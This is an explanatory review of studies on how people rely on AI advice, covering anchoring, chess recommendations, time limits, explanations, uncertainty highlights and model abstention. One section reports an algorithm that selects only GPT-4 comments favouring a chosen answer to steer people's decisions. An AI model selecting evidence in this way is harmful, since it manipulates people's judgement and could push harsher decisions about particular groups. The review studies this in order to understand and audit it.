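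All four experts then discussed both lists and agreed on a final one with 20 topics. The model's list had missed five of these: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. The researchers describe the missing topics as rare, but civil society advocacy covered 16.4% of the first set of interviews. The experts who had worked without the model strongly influenced the final list. If everybody had started from GPT-4's topics, the team might have overlooked policing even if everything they wrote down was true.

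This comparison involved only two people on each side, and differences between the interviews they read could explain part of the gap. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, since the experts cut down the 27 topics when they agreed on the final version.

In the second task, the experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs in new interviews. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels already in place. With the labels in place, average agreement with the model, corrected for chance, rose from 43.9% to 71.5%. Speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute among the three experts whose times the researchers used.

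Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, keeping them too close to the first answer they saw. That is plausible, but the experts may have accepted labels that were as good as the ones they would have chosen. Several labels can be reasonable for one paragraph, and the study had no independent answer key. Agreement also did not always rise with speed. One expert worked almost four times as fast with the model's labels but agreed with it only slightly more (62%, against 60%).

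Both parts of the study measured intermediate steps. Nobody used the topics or labels to make a policy decision, so it is unclear whether the missing topics or the extra agreement would have affected such a decision.

### Choosing which evidence people see

Narrowing what people see can also help them. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model recommended an answer and was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a separate comment on how each fact in the case, such as a person's education, might have led to the recommendation.

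The comments were a poor basis for checking the statistical model's recommendation. GPT-4 had no information about how the model had reached its answer, and it was instructed to explain the recommendation rather than assess it. The stated aim in the instructions was to increase people's trust in AI advice.

In the first experiment, 134 people judged income and 150 judged reoffending. The comments had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final decisions or on how often they followed wrong recommendations. It made no difference whether people saw all the comments at once or one at a time in random order.

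In the second experiment, with 447 and 397 people, an algorithm chose which comments some participants saw. It predicted what each person would have decided alone, combined that prediction with the recommendation to set a target answer, and showed comments likely to move the person towards it. These participants saw fewer comments (about three per case instead of five in the income task) and followed fewer wrong recommendations in both tasks. In the income task, they were also more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation. In the reoffending task, they were more accurate than people who saw the comments in other ways, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation.

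The algorithm worked by selecting evidence for one side. About two-thirds of the comments it showed supported the recommendation when the target matched it, but when the target differed, only 11% did for income and 15% for reoffending.

So people made better final decisions, but their independence contributed little to the improvement. They decided after an algorithm had picked an answer and chosen evidence to support it. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push people towards harsher decisions about particular groups. An auditor would need a record of the comments people didn't see as well as those they did.

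### Who sets the goals

People may hand over more of the decision than they realise, because a model that drafts or analyses something also has to settle many details. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, studied 638 real conversations in which people worked with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used a language model to break each conversation into goals and small requirements, and to trace who had introduced or influenced each one. For a day trip to New York, for instance, the goal might be an itinerary and one requirement a rest stop after lunch.

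Models did only 11% to 26% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the type of task. They rarely set the overall aim but contributed a larger share of the specific requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than users did.

Models also influenced requirements that users wrote themselves. The researchers examined 30 of these, and in 60% of them the user had been responding to a draft or other material from the model. A draft can help people discover what they want, but it can also keep them busy improving a version they wouldn't have chosen.

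This study measured the collaboration process but did not assess the quality of the results. Even small requirements can matter a great deal, however. For example, someone might ask a model whether a training programme raised sales, and the model might exclude every shop with incomplete records. If the weakest shops kept the worst records, that exclusion could determine the answer, even though a person set the question and wrote the conclusion.

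Asking people whether they or the model made these choices may not help much. After Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations, the participants changed their ratings of who had contributed what by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample was small, and a language model produced the analysis, although manual checks found it more than 90% accurate. Still, an organisation that wants to know who set the criteria for a decision should keep a record of the conversation.

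### Good advice that people can't follow up

Researchers can use chess to see what happens after a person accepts good advice, because the game continues and has a clear result. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues ran an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held official master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only warned them that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

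At critical moments, recommended moves improved players' decisions more than warnings did. But in the moves that followed, players who had received a recommendation made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who had received a warning thought harder at those moments and played better afterwards.

Players performed better with either kind of help than with none, so the later mistakes did not cancel out the benefit of the recommended moves. Among expert players, warnings alone gave over 70% of the benefit of recommendations. Weaker players gained less from warnings, presumably because knowing that a position is critical doesn't help much if they can't find a good move.

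Poulidis and colleagues think the recommendations interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort, which left them in unfamiliar positions once the help stopped. Players might also have struggled because the best move can lead to a position that is harder to play.

A chess engine chooses its move on the assumption that perfect play will follow. A complicated move might win 95% of games with perfect play afterwards but only 50% when a particular amateur plays on, while a simpler move might win 85% with perfect play and 65% with the amateur. The engine would recommend the complicated move, even though the amateur would win more often with the simpler one.

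Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given strength would move and how their games would end. The model could then choose the move with the best expected result for the player who had to continue the game.

In simulations with one piece of advice, this approach raised the win rate of weak players by just over two percentage points compared with the engine's move. For very strong players, the difference was about 0.3 points.

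The researchers then had 20 people play 600 games. Each game began just after a move by the engine, by the new model or by a human player. Players rated below 2000, who include most amateurs, did significantly better after the moves chosen for people like them than after the engine's moves. In the weakest group, the gap was more than 35 percentage points. Stronger players did equally well after both.

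The gap was so large because the researchers selected positions where they expected a big difference, so it is weak evidence about ordinary games. But the experiment helps explain the other one's result. Nobody received a recommendation, and every player came to the position fresh, so an interrupted train of thought can't explain the weaker results after the engine's moves. The positions themselves must have been harder for amateurs to play. Both experiments measured the final result, so they could detect harm that a score for the single move would have missed.

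The amount of later help also matters. In further simulations, Narayanan and colleagues let the computer step in repeatedly. For weak players, moves chosen to suit them worked better than the engine's moves as long as the computer made no more than about half of the moves. Beyond that, the engine's moves worked better because the engine often played the follow-up moves itself.

The same problem could arise at work. A model might recommend an elaborate contract that works very well if an expert manages it for the next five years. A small firm with no such expert may do better with a simpler contract, but the model won't necessarily recommend one unless somebody tells it who will manage the contract.

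### Working closely and choosing badly

How actively the model takes part in an early step can also affect a later one. In *When working closely with AI backfires*, Przegalińska describes an experiment in which 221 employees in Germany and the Netherlands developed business ideas with an assistant built on GPT-4o. For roughly half of them, the assistant acted as an equal partner that started conversations and offered ideas unprompted. For the others, it waited for requests and deferred to the employee. Each employee then picked the best idea from the session and wrote a plan for carrying it out.

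Trained raters gave the chosen ideas an average of 2.76 out of 5 in the group with the active partner and 3.24 in the other. The difference nearly disappeared when the ideas were highly original. Przegalińska suggests that constant exchanges with the assistant broke up people's attention, so they had trouble stepping back to judge the ideas.

People chose from the ideas in their own sessions, so some may have had worse ideas to choose from. The experiment also had no group without the assistant, so it can't show whether either way of using the model was better than working alone.

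The results for the implementation plans were different. Close collaboration tended to make the plans worse, but mainly for people who used little of the assistant's wording. People who used more of it generally wrote better plans. The researchers didn't assign people to copy more or less, so other differences between the participants might explain this. But the assistant may also have been good at turning an idea into an orderly plan, even if its constant presence made choosing the idea harder.

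### Choosing which steps to hand over

A model that handles only intermediate steps can still make the final decision worse, so an organisation has to consider each step separately. The best steps to hand over are those where people can easily check the output against an independent source and would not learn anything they need later by doing the work themselves. In hiring, a model could extract each candidate's licences and years of experience and link every entry to the relevant line of the application. Checking an entry would take seconds, though somebody would also have to check a sample of applications for facts the model left out.

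Setting the criteria is a riskier step to hand over to the model, even if its suggestions are good. The criteria determine what counts as a mistake in all the later steps, and nothing in those steps reveals that a criterion is missing. The same applies to listing the options or dividing a problem into parts. A model can still contribute to these steps if at least one person makes their own list without seeing the model's and the team compares the two.

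People who have to carry on without the model should get advice they can build on. An experienced loan officer may need only a warning that a case is unusual, while a new one may need a recommendation and enough explanation to answer the customer's questions. If the work is urgent, or the model will also carry out the remaining steps, the person's understanding matters less and it may be right to give the best recommendation.

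Reviewers should check the steps where errors are most common and most harmful. Suppose the model is wrong 2% of the time in each of four steps and 15% of the time in a fifth. Without checking, all five steps are correct 78% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in the four reliable steps raises this to 82%. The same reviewer would raise it to 87% by checking only the fifth step, in a quarter of the time if each step takes equally long to check.

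Some steps are better left entirely to the model. If it sets alarms correctly 95% of the time, but only 75% of the time after people edit its plan, asking people to edit every plan makes the results worse. A few spot checks would show whether the model was still performing well.

These choices are guesses until somebody tests them. An organisation could randomly assign similar cases to two versions of the process, one where the model prepares the shortlist and one where staff do. Graders could then judge the final decisions without knowing which version produced them. The organisation should also record how long each version takes. Scoring only the shortlists would be quicker, but a good shortlist can still lead to a bad appointment if the people choosing from it don't know the candidates well enough.

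## Whether to think first or consult the model first

People who keep control of a decision still have to choose when to consult the model. Asking at the start gives them a quick overview, but they may never form an independent view. If they think first, they can compare their view with the model's, but they may have too little time left to use the answer or be unwilling to change their minds. The better order seems to depend largely on how much time they have.

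Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 people recruited online. Participants played city council members. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Each participant had to accept or reject the offer and justify the decision in an essay, using seven documents of mixed relevance and reliability. The documents included a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a pamphlet from campaigners and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

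Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot study without a time limit had taken 20 minutes on average. Random assignment determined whether participants could use a chatbot for the first third of their time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had access to all seven documents.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on how trustworthy a document was. It lost a point for each invented claim, writing error or repeated argument. Participants then summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

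| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes and the worst when they had 30. The effect of access depended on the time available (p < 0.001 for the interaction).

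The individual comparisons are less certain, and only the two differences marked with an asterisk were statistically significant. The effect sizes below are based on a standard deviation (SD) of about 2.9 points for essay scores, inferred from the standard errors.

| Comparison of essay scores | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third minus last third | +1.94 (0.66 SD)* | −1.26 (−0.43 SD) |
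| Throughout minus last third | +1.63 (0.56 SD)* | −1.06 (−0.36 SD) |
| First third minus never | +1.05 (0.36 SD) | −1.25 (−0.43 SD) |
| Throughout minus never | +0.74 (0.25 SD) | −1.05 (−0.36 SD) |
| Last third minus never | −0.89 (−0.30 SD) | +0.01 (0.00 SD) |

The top row is the cleanest test of order, because both groups had the chatbot for a third of their time. Under time pressure, early access was clearly better than late access. People in the late group had the chatbot for only about the last three minutes, and 38% of them said they used it little or not at all.

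The evidence that early access lowered scores when people had 30 minutes is weaker. The two groups that started with the chatbot averaged about 1.2 points lower than the two that started alone, with a standard error of about 0.4. Chance would not easily produce a gap that large, but the comparison was made after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

### Why the extra time was wasted

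Having 30 minutes instead of 10 added 3.9 points for people with late access to the chatbot and 3.0 for people with no access. It added only 1.2 points for people with access throughout and 0.7 for people with early access.

People who started alone used the extra time to go back to the sources. With 30 minutes, people without the chatbot looked at an average of 3.63 documents while writing, compared with 2.42 for people who had it throughout. With 30 minutes instead of 10, the groups that started alone also made about two more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, while the groups that started with the chatbot added almost none.

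Errors by the chatbot probably don't explain this, because Zhi and colleagues never saw it misrepresent a document in their tests and pilots. Wholesale copying probably doesn't explain it either, since no more than 15% of any group pasted the chatbot's text into their essays. Among people given 30 minutes, those who started with the chatbot most often said they had used it to check or clarify the content of the documents. They used it fairly sensibly but still seem to have stopped exploring too soon.

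By one measure, people with constant access relied on the chatbot too little. When they had 30 minutes, its replies to them contained an average of 6.73 valid arguments, but their essays contained only 4.42. Someone who had copied every argument would have beaten the average of every group on that part of the score. But they would have learned little about the case, which matters if a council member has to answer questions at the meeting.

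The recall scores suggest that this drawback is real. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered about one document fewer than those who never had it (2.03 versus 2.99), a difference of roughly 0.6 SD. The gap for those with early access was slightly smaller and only borderline significant. Among people given 10 minutes, recall was about equally low in every group.

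With 30 minutes, late access to the chatbot also made essays less one-sided. People who got it at the end made about as many arguments as people without it, but the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.42, compared with 4.41. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer added about two in favour after consulting the chatbot. One of them had asked only whether the city should accept the money, and got a list of pros and cons.

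Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely reflected these effects. People given 30 minutes rated themselves somewhat higher than people given 10, but the ratings did not differ significantly according to when participants could use the chatbot. A manager who asked staff which order worked better for them might therefore hear that the order made no difference.

The experiment can't show which order leads to the better decision, since the offer had no agreed right answer. The scoring also rewards quantity, so a council member who found one decisive argument would score lower than one who listed five weak ones.

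### Generating ideas and practising mathematics

Earlier experiments also supported thinking first, though they measured different things. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list arguments for a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

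People who started alone submitted more ideas than those who consulted the model first (5.57 against 3.87), but the difference was statistically borderline (p = 0.063). Their ideas also overlapped less with the model's wording, a fairly large difference of 0.75 standard deviations (d = 0.75). They felt more ownership of the result and more confidence in their creativity.

The study's design partly explains these results. Nobody could borrow from the model while writing their first three ideas, so less overlap was almost guaranteed. Having to write three ideas before getting help may also have raised the total, because people with the model from the start could submit three and stop. Qin and colleagues did not score how good the arguments were. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

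The evidence from mathematics is about learning. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people practise high-school problems and then take a test without help. In the first experiment, some of the 1,200 participants tried each practice problem before seeing the answer, and others tried it afterwards. Some saw only the answer, and others also saw a model's explanation.

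The explanations improved test results, most of all for people who had tried the problems first. People who consulted the model before trying also tended to do better than people who got no explanation. This matters for an employee who will later have to handle similar cases alone, but we can infer little from it about a one-time decision.

### How the first opinion becomes an anchor

People who anchor on the first answer they see adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort, so they often stop too soon. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that an AI recommendation is this kind of anchor, and that people in a hurry stop adjusting even earlier.

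Suppose a manager working alone would estimate a repair at $40,000, and a model estimates $60,000. If the manager sees the model's figure first, they might adjust it down to $53,000. If they write down their own figure first and then move a third of the way towards the model's, as people typically do with advice, they end up at about $47,000. Consulting the model first gives the better estimate if the repair really costs $55,000, and thinking first does if it costs $45,000. The better order depends on whether the person or the model is more likely to be right.

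A first judgement is harder to misremember if it is written down. A manager who only thought "about 40" may later remember having thought "about 50", just as pilots remembered cues that had not been there. With a written record, the manager can also see exactly where they disagree with the model, and an auditor has the first answer needed to measure reliance.

Making a judgement first can lead people to reject good advice. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer. They also describe research by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to reconsider after seeing the AI's advice usually made them rely on it less. Asking people for a first answer and then rushing their second may therefore be the worst arrangement when the model is good.

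Doctors sometimes discount good advice too. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, yet showing them its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. The report does not attribute this to when they saw the output, but requiring such doctors to commit to their own reading first could well make the problem worse.

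### Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of order with 70 doctors. The doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. One group saw the model's opinion before forming their own. The other group wrote down their answers first, pasted them into the chat with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. The model could also compare the two opinions and comment on each diagnosis.

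Doctors scored 85% when they consulted the model first and 82% when they answered on their own first. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. Both scores were higher than the 75% baseline, which came from the second group's initial answers, given without the model.

Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's treatment. Anchoring on the model may have helped, because the model alone averaged 87%. The doctors took only 10 to 12 minutes per case, so the result fits what Zhi and colleagues found with 10 minutes. But doctors know far more about diagnosis than online participants know about water contamination, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

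A second opinion from a model can do harm even when the doctor thinks first. Among doctors who answered first, the score for these decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, warns that a plausible answer can move a doctor in the wrong direction.

Everett and colleagues also found that the model could anchor on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the model was given them, and 3% of the time when it was not. Telling the model to disregard the doctor's answers did not reliably prevent this. A doctor can get an independent second opinion by asking the model in a chat that doesn't contain their own diagnoses, then comparing the two.

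### Working against the clock

Time pressure can make people more likely to accept bad advice, but a 30-second limit made no clear difference in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Swaroop and colleagues found a larger effect, using puzzles in which people applied a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could. Some saw timers that suggested spending one minute per puzzle.

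| Condition | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, AI first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, AI first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, the order made no significant difference. With one, people who saw the AI's advice first followed significantly more of its bad recommendations, but they were also faster, and their average score was about the same.

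Over 20 minutes, those averages come to about 29 puzzles and 22 points for people who saw the AI's advice first, and about 22 puzzles and 17 points for people who answered first. Seeing the advice first is better if the aim is to get through a queue and mistakes do little harm. If the number of cases is fixed, answering first takes about a third longer for little or no gain in average accuracy, though it might still be worthwhile if following bad advice is especially harmful.

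Answering before seeing the advice may help some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues separately analysed the half of participants who followed bad advice most often. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The other half did about equally well in either order. This analysis was exploratory, but how much a person over-relied was fairly stable during the session, so an organisation could plant errors in the advice to find out who needs to answer first.

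In a separate experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same people, who continued to hurry after the timer was turned off. Staff who have just come through a busy period might do the same, so giving them more time may not be enough to change how they use a model.

Time pressure doesn't always make people faster, either. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) studied simulated customer service in which people received advice from an algorithm that was not a language model. People followed the advice more when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was good. But they served customers faster than people without an algorithm only when both conditions held. Otherwise, they may have spent any time the advice saved on deciding whether to take it. A University of Michigan article about the experiment, *Do algorithm technologies improve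 efficiency*, describes this as reluctance to use an algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions.

A model's advice can improve decisions with or without a deadline. In *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024), clinicians ordered scans for simulated patients, some with a time limit and some without. The model's recommendations raised accuracy by 14 percentage points in one group and 11 in the other, too small a difference to suggest that the deadline mattered.

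### A ten-minute decision and a half-day one

Whether ten minutes is a short time depends on the task. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, early access to the model led to scores 1.94 points higher than late access at 10 minutes, but 1.26 points lower at 30. If the difference changed steadily in between, the two would be equal at about 22 minutes, close to the 20 minutes that people took in the pilot without a limit. Two time limits are too few to establish where the crossover lies, but they suggest a rule of thumb that consulting the model first is better when there is clearly less time than the task would take at an unhurried pace, and starting alone is better when there is clearly more.

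Suppose a food company's duty manager learns that a batch of soup may contain an undeclared allergen. The lorry leaves in ten minutes, and reading the seven relevant messages properly would take twenty. The manager should ask the model straight away for the main reasons to hold or release the lorry, each linked to the message it comes from.

That might take three minutes. The manager can spend the next five minutes reading the one or two messages that matter most, such as the laboratory result, and the last two minutes deciding. Writing a full first judgement would take time the manager needs for the sources. If the evidence is still unclear, the lorry should stay, because a late delivery does much less harm than an allergic reaction.

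That afternoon, the manager has four hours to decide whether the company should keep the supplier that caused the problem. Reading the file takes about two hours, so there is time to think first. The manager reads it without the model, then writes down the criteria, a provisional decision, the reasons for it and what evidence would change it. Under the experiment's late-access schedule, the reading and writing take up to two hours and forty minutes, which leaves eighty minutes to consult the model.

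The manager then gives the model the file in a new chat, without the provisional decision, and asks for a recommendation and the best case for each side. The manager has to check any new point against the file before relying on it. Eighty minutes is long enough to change the decision, which matters because people who have to reconsider in a hurry tend to stick with their first answer.

If the model recommends dropping the supplier and the manager had planned to keep it, the manager should work out why the two conclusions differ. If the difference is over a fact, such as the date of the last inspection, the manager can probably settle it by checking the file. If it is over how much risk the company should accept, the recommendation can help the manager see what they overlooked, but the choice remains the manager's.

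## Which safeguards make people check

A safeguard against over-reliance can make people reject good suggestions along with bad ones, so an organisation has to count both. Suppose a safeguard raises people's accuracy by g percentage points when the model is wrong and lowers it by l points when the model is right. If the model is right in a share p of cases, average accuracy rises only when

(1 − p)·g > p·l

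When a model is right 60% of the time, a one-point drop in people's accuracy on its right suggestions cancels a 1.5-point gain on its wrong ones, and when it is right 95% of the time, the same drop cancels a 19-point gain. A warning that works well in an experiment with many planted errors could therefore do harm in an office where nearly every suggestion is right.

Safeguards take time, and people work around the ones they dislike. Paying people while giving them feedback changes how they approach a task, as does having them think for themselves first. Most other safeguards either add reasons or signs of doubt to what the model shows, or make its suggestions harder to adopt.

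### Explanations

An explanation can expose the mistake in a suggestion, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. Two recent experiments had opposite results.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals entered in a 2024 health competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to a UMass seminar announcement, the recommendations came from GPT-4 and 72 of the evaluators were experts.

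iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that evaluators who saw a rationale relied on the AI more and were less likely to challenge it when it was wrong. It quotes the researchers' conclusion that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* reports that evaluators both passed over promising ideas and approved ones that experts considered weak.

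*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each of 80 science and engineering students answered ten hard questions, of which GPT-5 got six right and four wrong. In the table, correcting a wrong answer means rejecting it and choosing the right one.

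| Shown with the model's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations helped both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the explanations would score better under the formula at any level of model accuracy. Students who saw them also scored above the model's 60%, though they still missed more than half of its errors.

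The evidence on errors is limited because each group had only 20 students. The extra corrections were 16 answers out of 80. The paper also reports the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the gain in corrections was statistically significant.

One possible reason for the conflict is that law-test questions are easier to check. Each contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a proposal can't show whether a health project will succeed. This fits the idea that people check when checking takes little effort, but it can't fully explain the conflict. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 study that also used law-test questions, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Cohen and colleagues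 took their expert explanations from that study.

The explanations may also have differed in what they covered. Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option and did not edit the result, so when the model chose the wrong answer, students could still read its comment on the right one. An argument for a single verdict gives the reader less information to check it against.

The same researchers' experiments with visual puzzles offer some support for this. They prompted the model to explain just the option it rated best, and the 20 people who saw those explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation in words or as a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose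 only after the explanation. The comparison can't isolate the benefit of explaining every option, because pictures are hard to explain in words and these explanations came from a different model.

Lane and colleagues attribute their result to the mental load of rapid screening. Their evaluators made only about 13 decisions each, but may have made them quickly. The students earned money for every right answer and had more reason to read closely. Neither experiment varied the workload, so this explanation remains untested.

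The two experiments also defined a wrong answer differently. The law test has an answer key, but the screening experiment used the opinions of four experts as its benchmark, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Some evaluators who accepted a "wrong" recommendation may therefore have had a defensible view.

A model's reasons can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, had 162 people with medical training or clinical experience answer exam questions, read a model's analysis and then reconsider. Their overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. When both the person and the model started with a wrong answer, the person switched to the right one in 17.4% of cases. Some of these corrections may have come from looking at the question a second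 time.

The participants' own accounts are less encouraging, since in 58.9% of the rationales that Cheng and colleagues coded, people had deferred to the AI because they saw it as a reliable or expert source. The harm from this varied by model. GPT-5.1's analyses led people from a wrong answer to a right one in 25.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 2.4%, while the figures for one small open model were 15.1% and 6.6%. Nobody saw an answer without an analysis, so the study can't show how much the analyses added to the effect of the answers alone.

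The results of older experiments are just as mixed. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 68% to 74%. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation. They followed 62.5% when the explanation showed which features had mattered, but 70.9% when it gave a predicted outcome.

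The most promising design is an explanation that covers every serious option and lets the reader check it against the source. A company could test this by giving half of its reviewers an argument for one verdict and the other half a comment on each option. Both groups would see the same planted errors.

### Signals of doubt

People may still rate a tool highly when it misleads them. In the SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, fewer than half of those using AI search chose the right car from the pair on which the model tended to err. Yet the group rated the experience 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for ordinary search. All 11 people who sent the model four or more queries about that pair got accurate replies and chose correctly.

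In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, the researchers tried to prompt such extra queries. A language model assigns a probability to each small piece of text it generates, and the search tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only the red highlights, another also saw the remaining measurements in green, and a third saw plain text.

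On the pair where the model's first reply was likely to be wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. All three groups had high accuracy on the two easy pairs.

The highlights made people check more selectively. Among those who began by asking the model to compare both cars, 5 of 24 who saw highlights asked a useful follow-up question on an easy pair, and 15 of 31 did so on the difficult one. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either pair. The extra queries took some time, but the highlights did not significantly change how people rated the tool.

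These conditions were close to ideal for highlighting. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the difficult pair, so the errors tended to fall on figures with low model confidence, and a second query could fix them. At work, a model may give a wrong figure with high confidence and repeat it when someone asks again.

Cohen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was overconfident on the law test, often giving very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students who saw these probabilities along with the model's answers corrected 7.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than students who saw only the answers, but they also followed 7.5 points fewer of the right ones. By the formula, showing the probabilities is therefore worthwhile only if the model is right less than half the time.

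On the visual puzzles, a different model spread its probabilities more widely. People who saw these probabilities got 60.5% of the puzzles right and corrected 37.5% of the model's errors, the highest correction rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers then calculated the result of using the AI's answer when its first option led the second by more than ten points, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, so people may do better if that lead is used to select which cases they handle than if they have to interpret it themselves.

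Flagging suggestions that are likely to be wrong can save reviewers work, even if the flags are imperfect. But the flags will miss some errors, so staff should not assume that an unflagged suggestion is correct.

### Longer and shorter answers

A short answer may give too little reasoning to check, and a long one may discourage people from reading it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge whether GPT-5's answers to 15 critical thinking questions were correct. For seven of the questions, the researchers left the reasoning intact but changed the conclusion to a wrong one.

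People caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short answers and 31% in long ones. They also recognised 81% of correct medium-length answers, compared with 72% of correct short answers and 80% of correct long ones, so the apparent advantage of medium-length answers did not come from people rejecting more of them.

The differences may have little to do with length. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups afterwards. Each group had only two or three wrong answers, on different questions, so one unusually easy question could change the result. A better test would give people the same wrong answer at different lengths.

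The low catch rates are a stronger warning. Participants only had to judge the answers, and the reasoning no longer supported the conclusion, yet they caught fewer than the half of the errors in the short and long answers that random guessing would have caught.

### Models that decline to answer

A model can also withhold suggestions that are likely to be wrong, so people don't have to catch those errors themselves. But this may lead people to trust the model's other suggestions more or less than before.

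*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this reaction in 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. The AI told one group that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. The other group always received advice. The researchers compared how often people in each group changed their answer to match the AI's on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

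Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted the AI's advice if it had sometimes given none, compared with 38.2% if it had always given some. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had sometimes given no advice (68.1%, compared with 73.4%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The silence seems to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of the advice. When their first answer was poor, those who always received advice became less willing to accept it as the session went on (from 56.7% to 41.4%), while those who had experienced silence did not. The experts who had experienced silence also found the advice about 20% less burdensome, but this lighter burden accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

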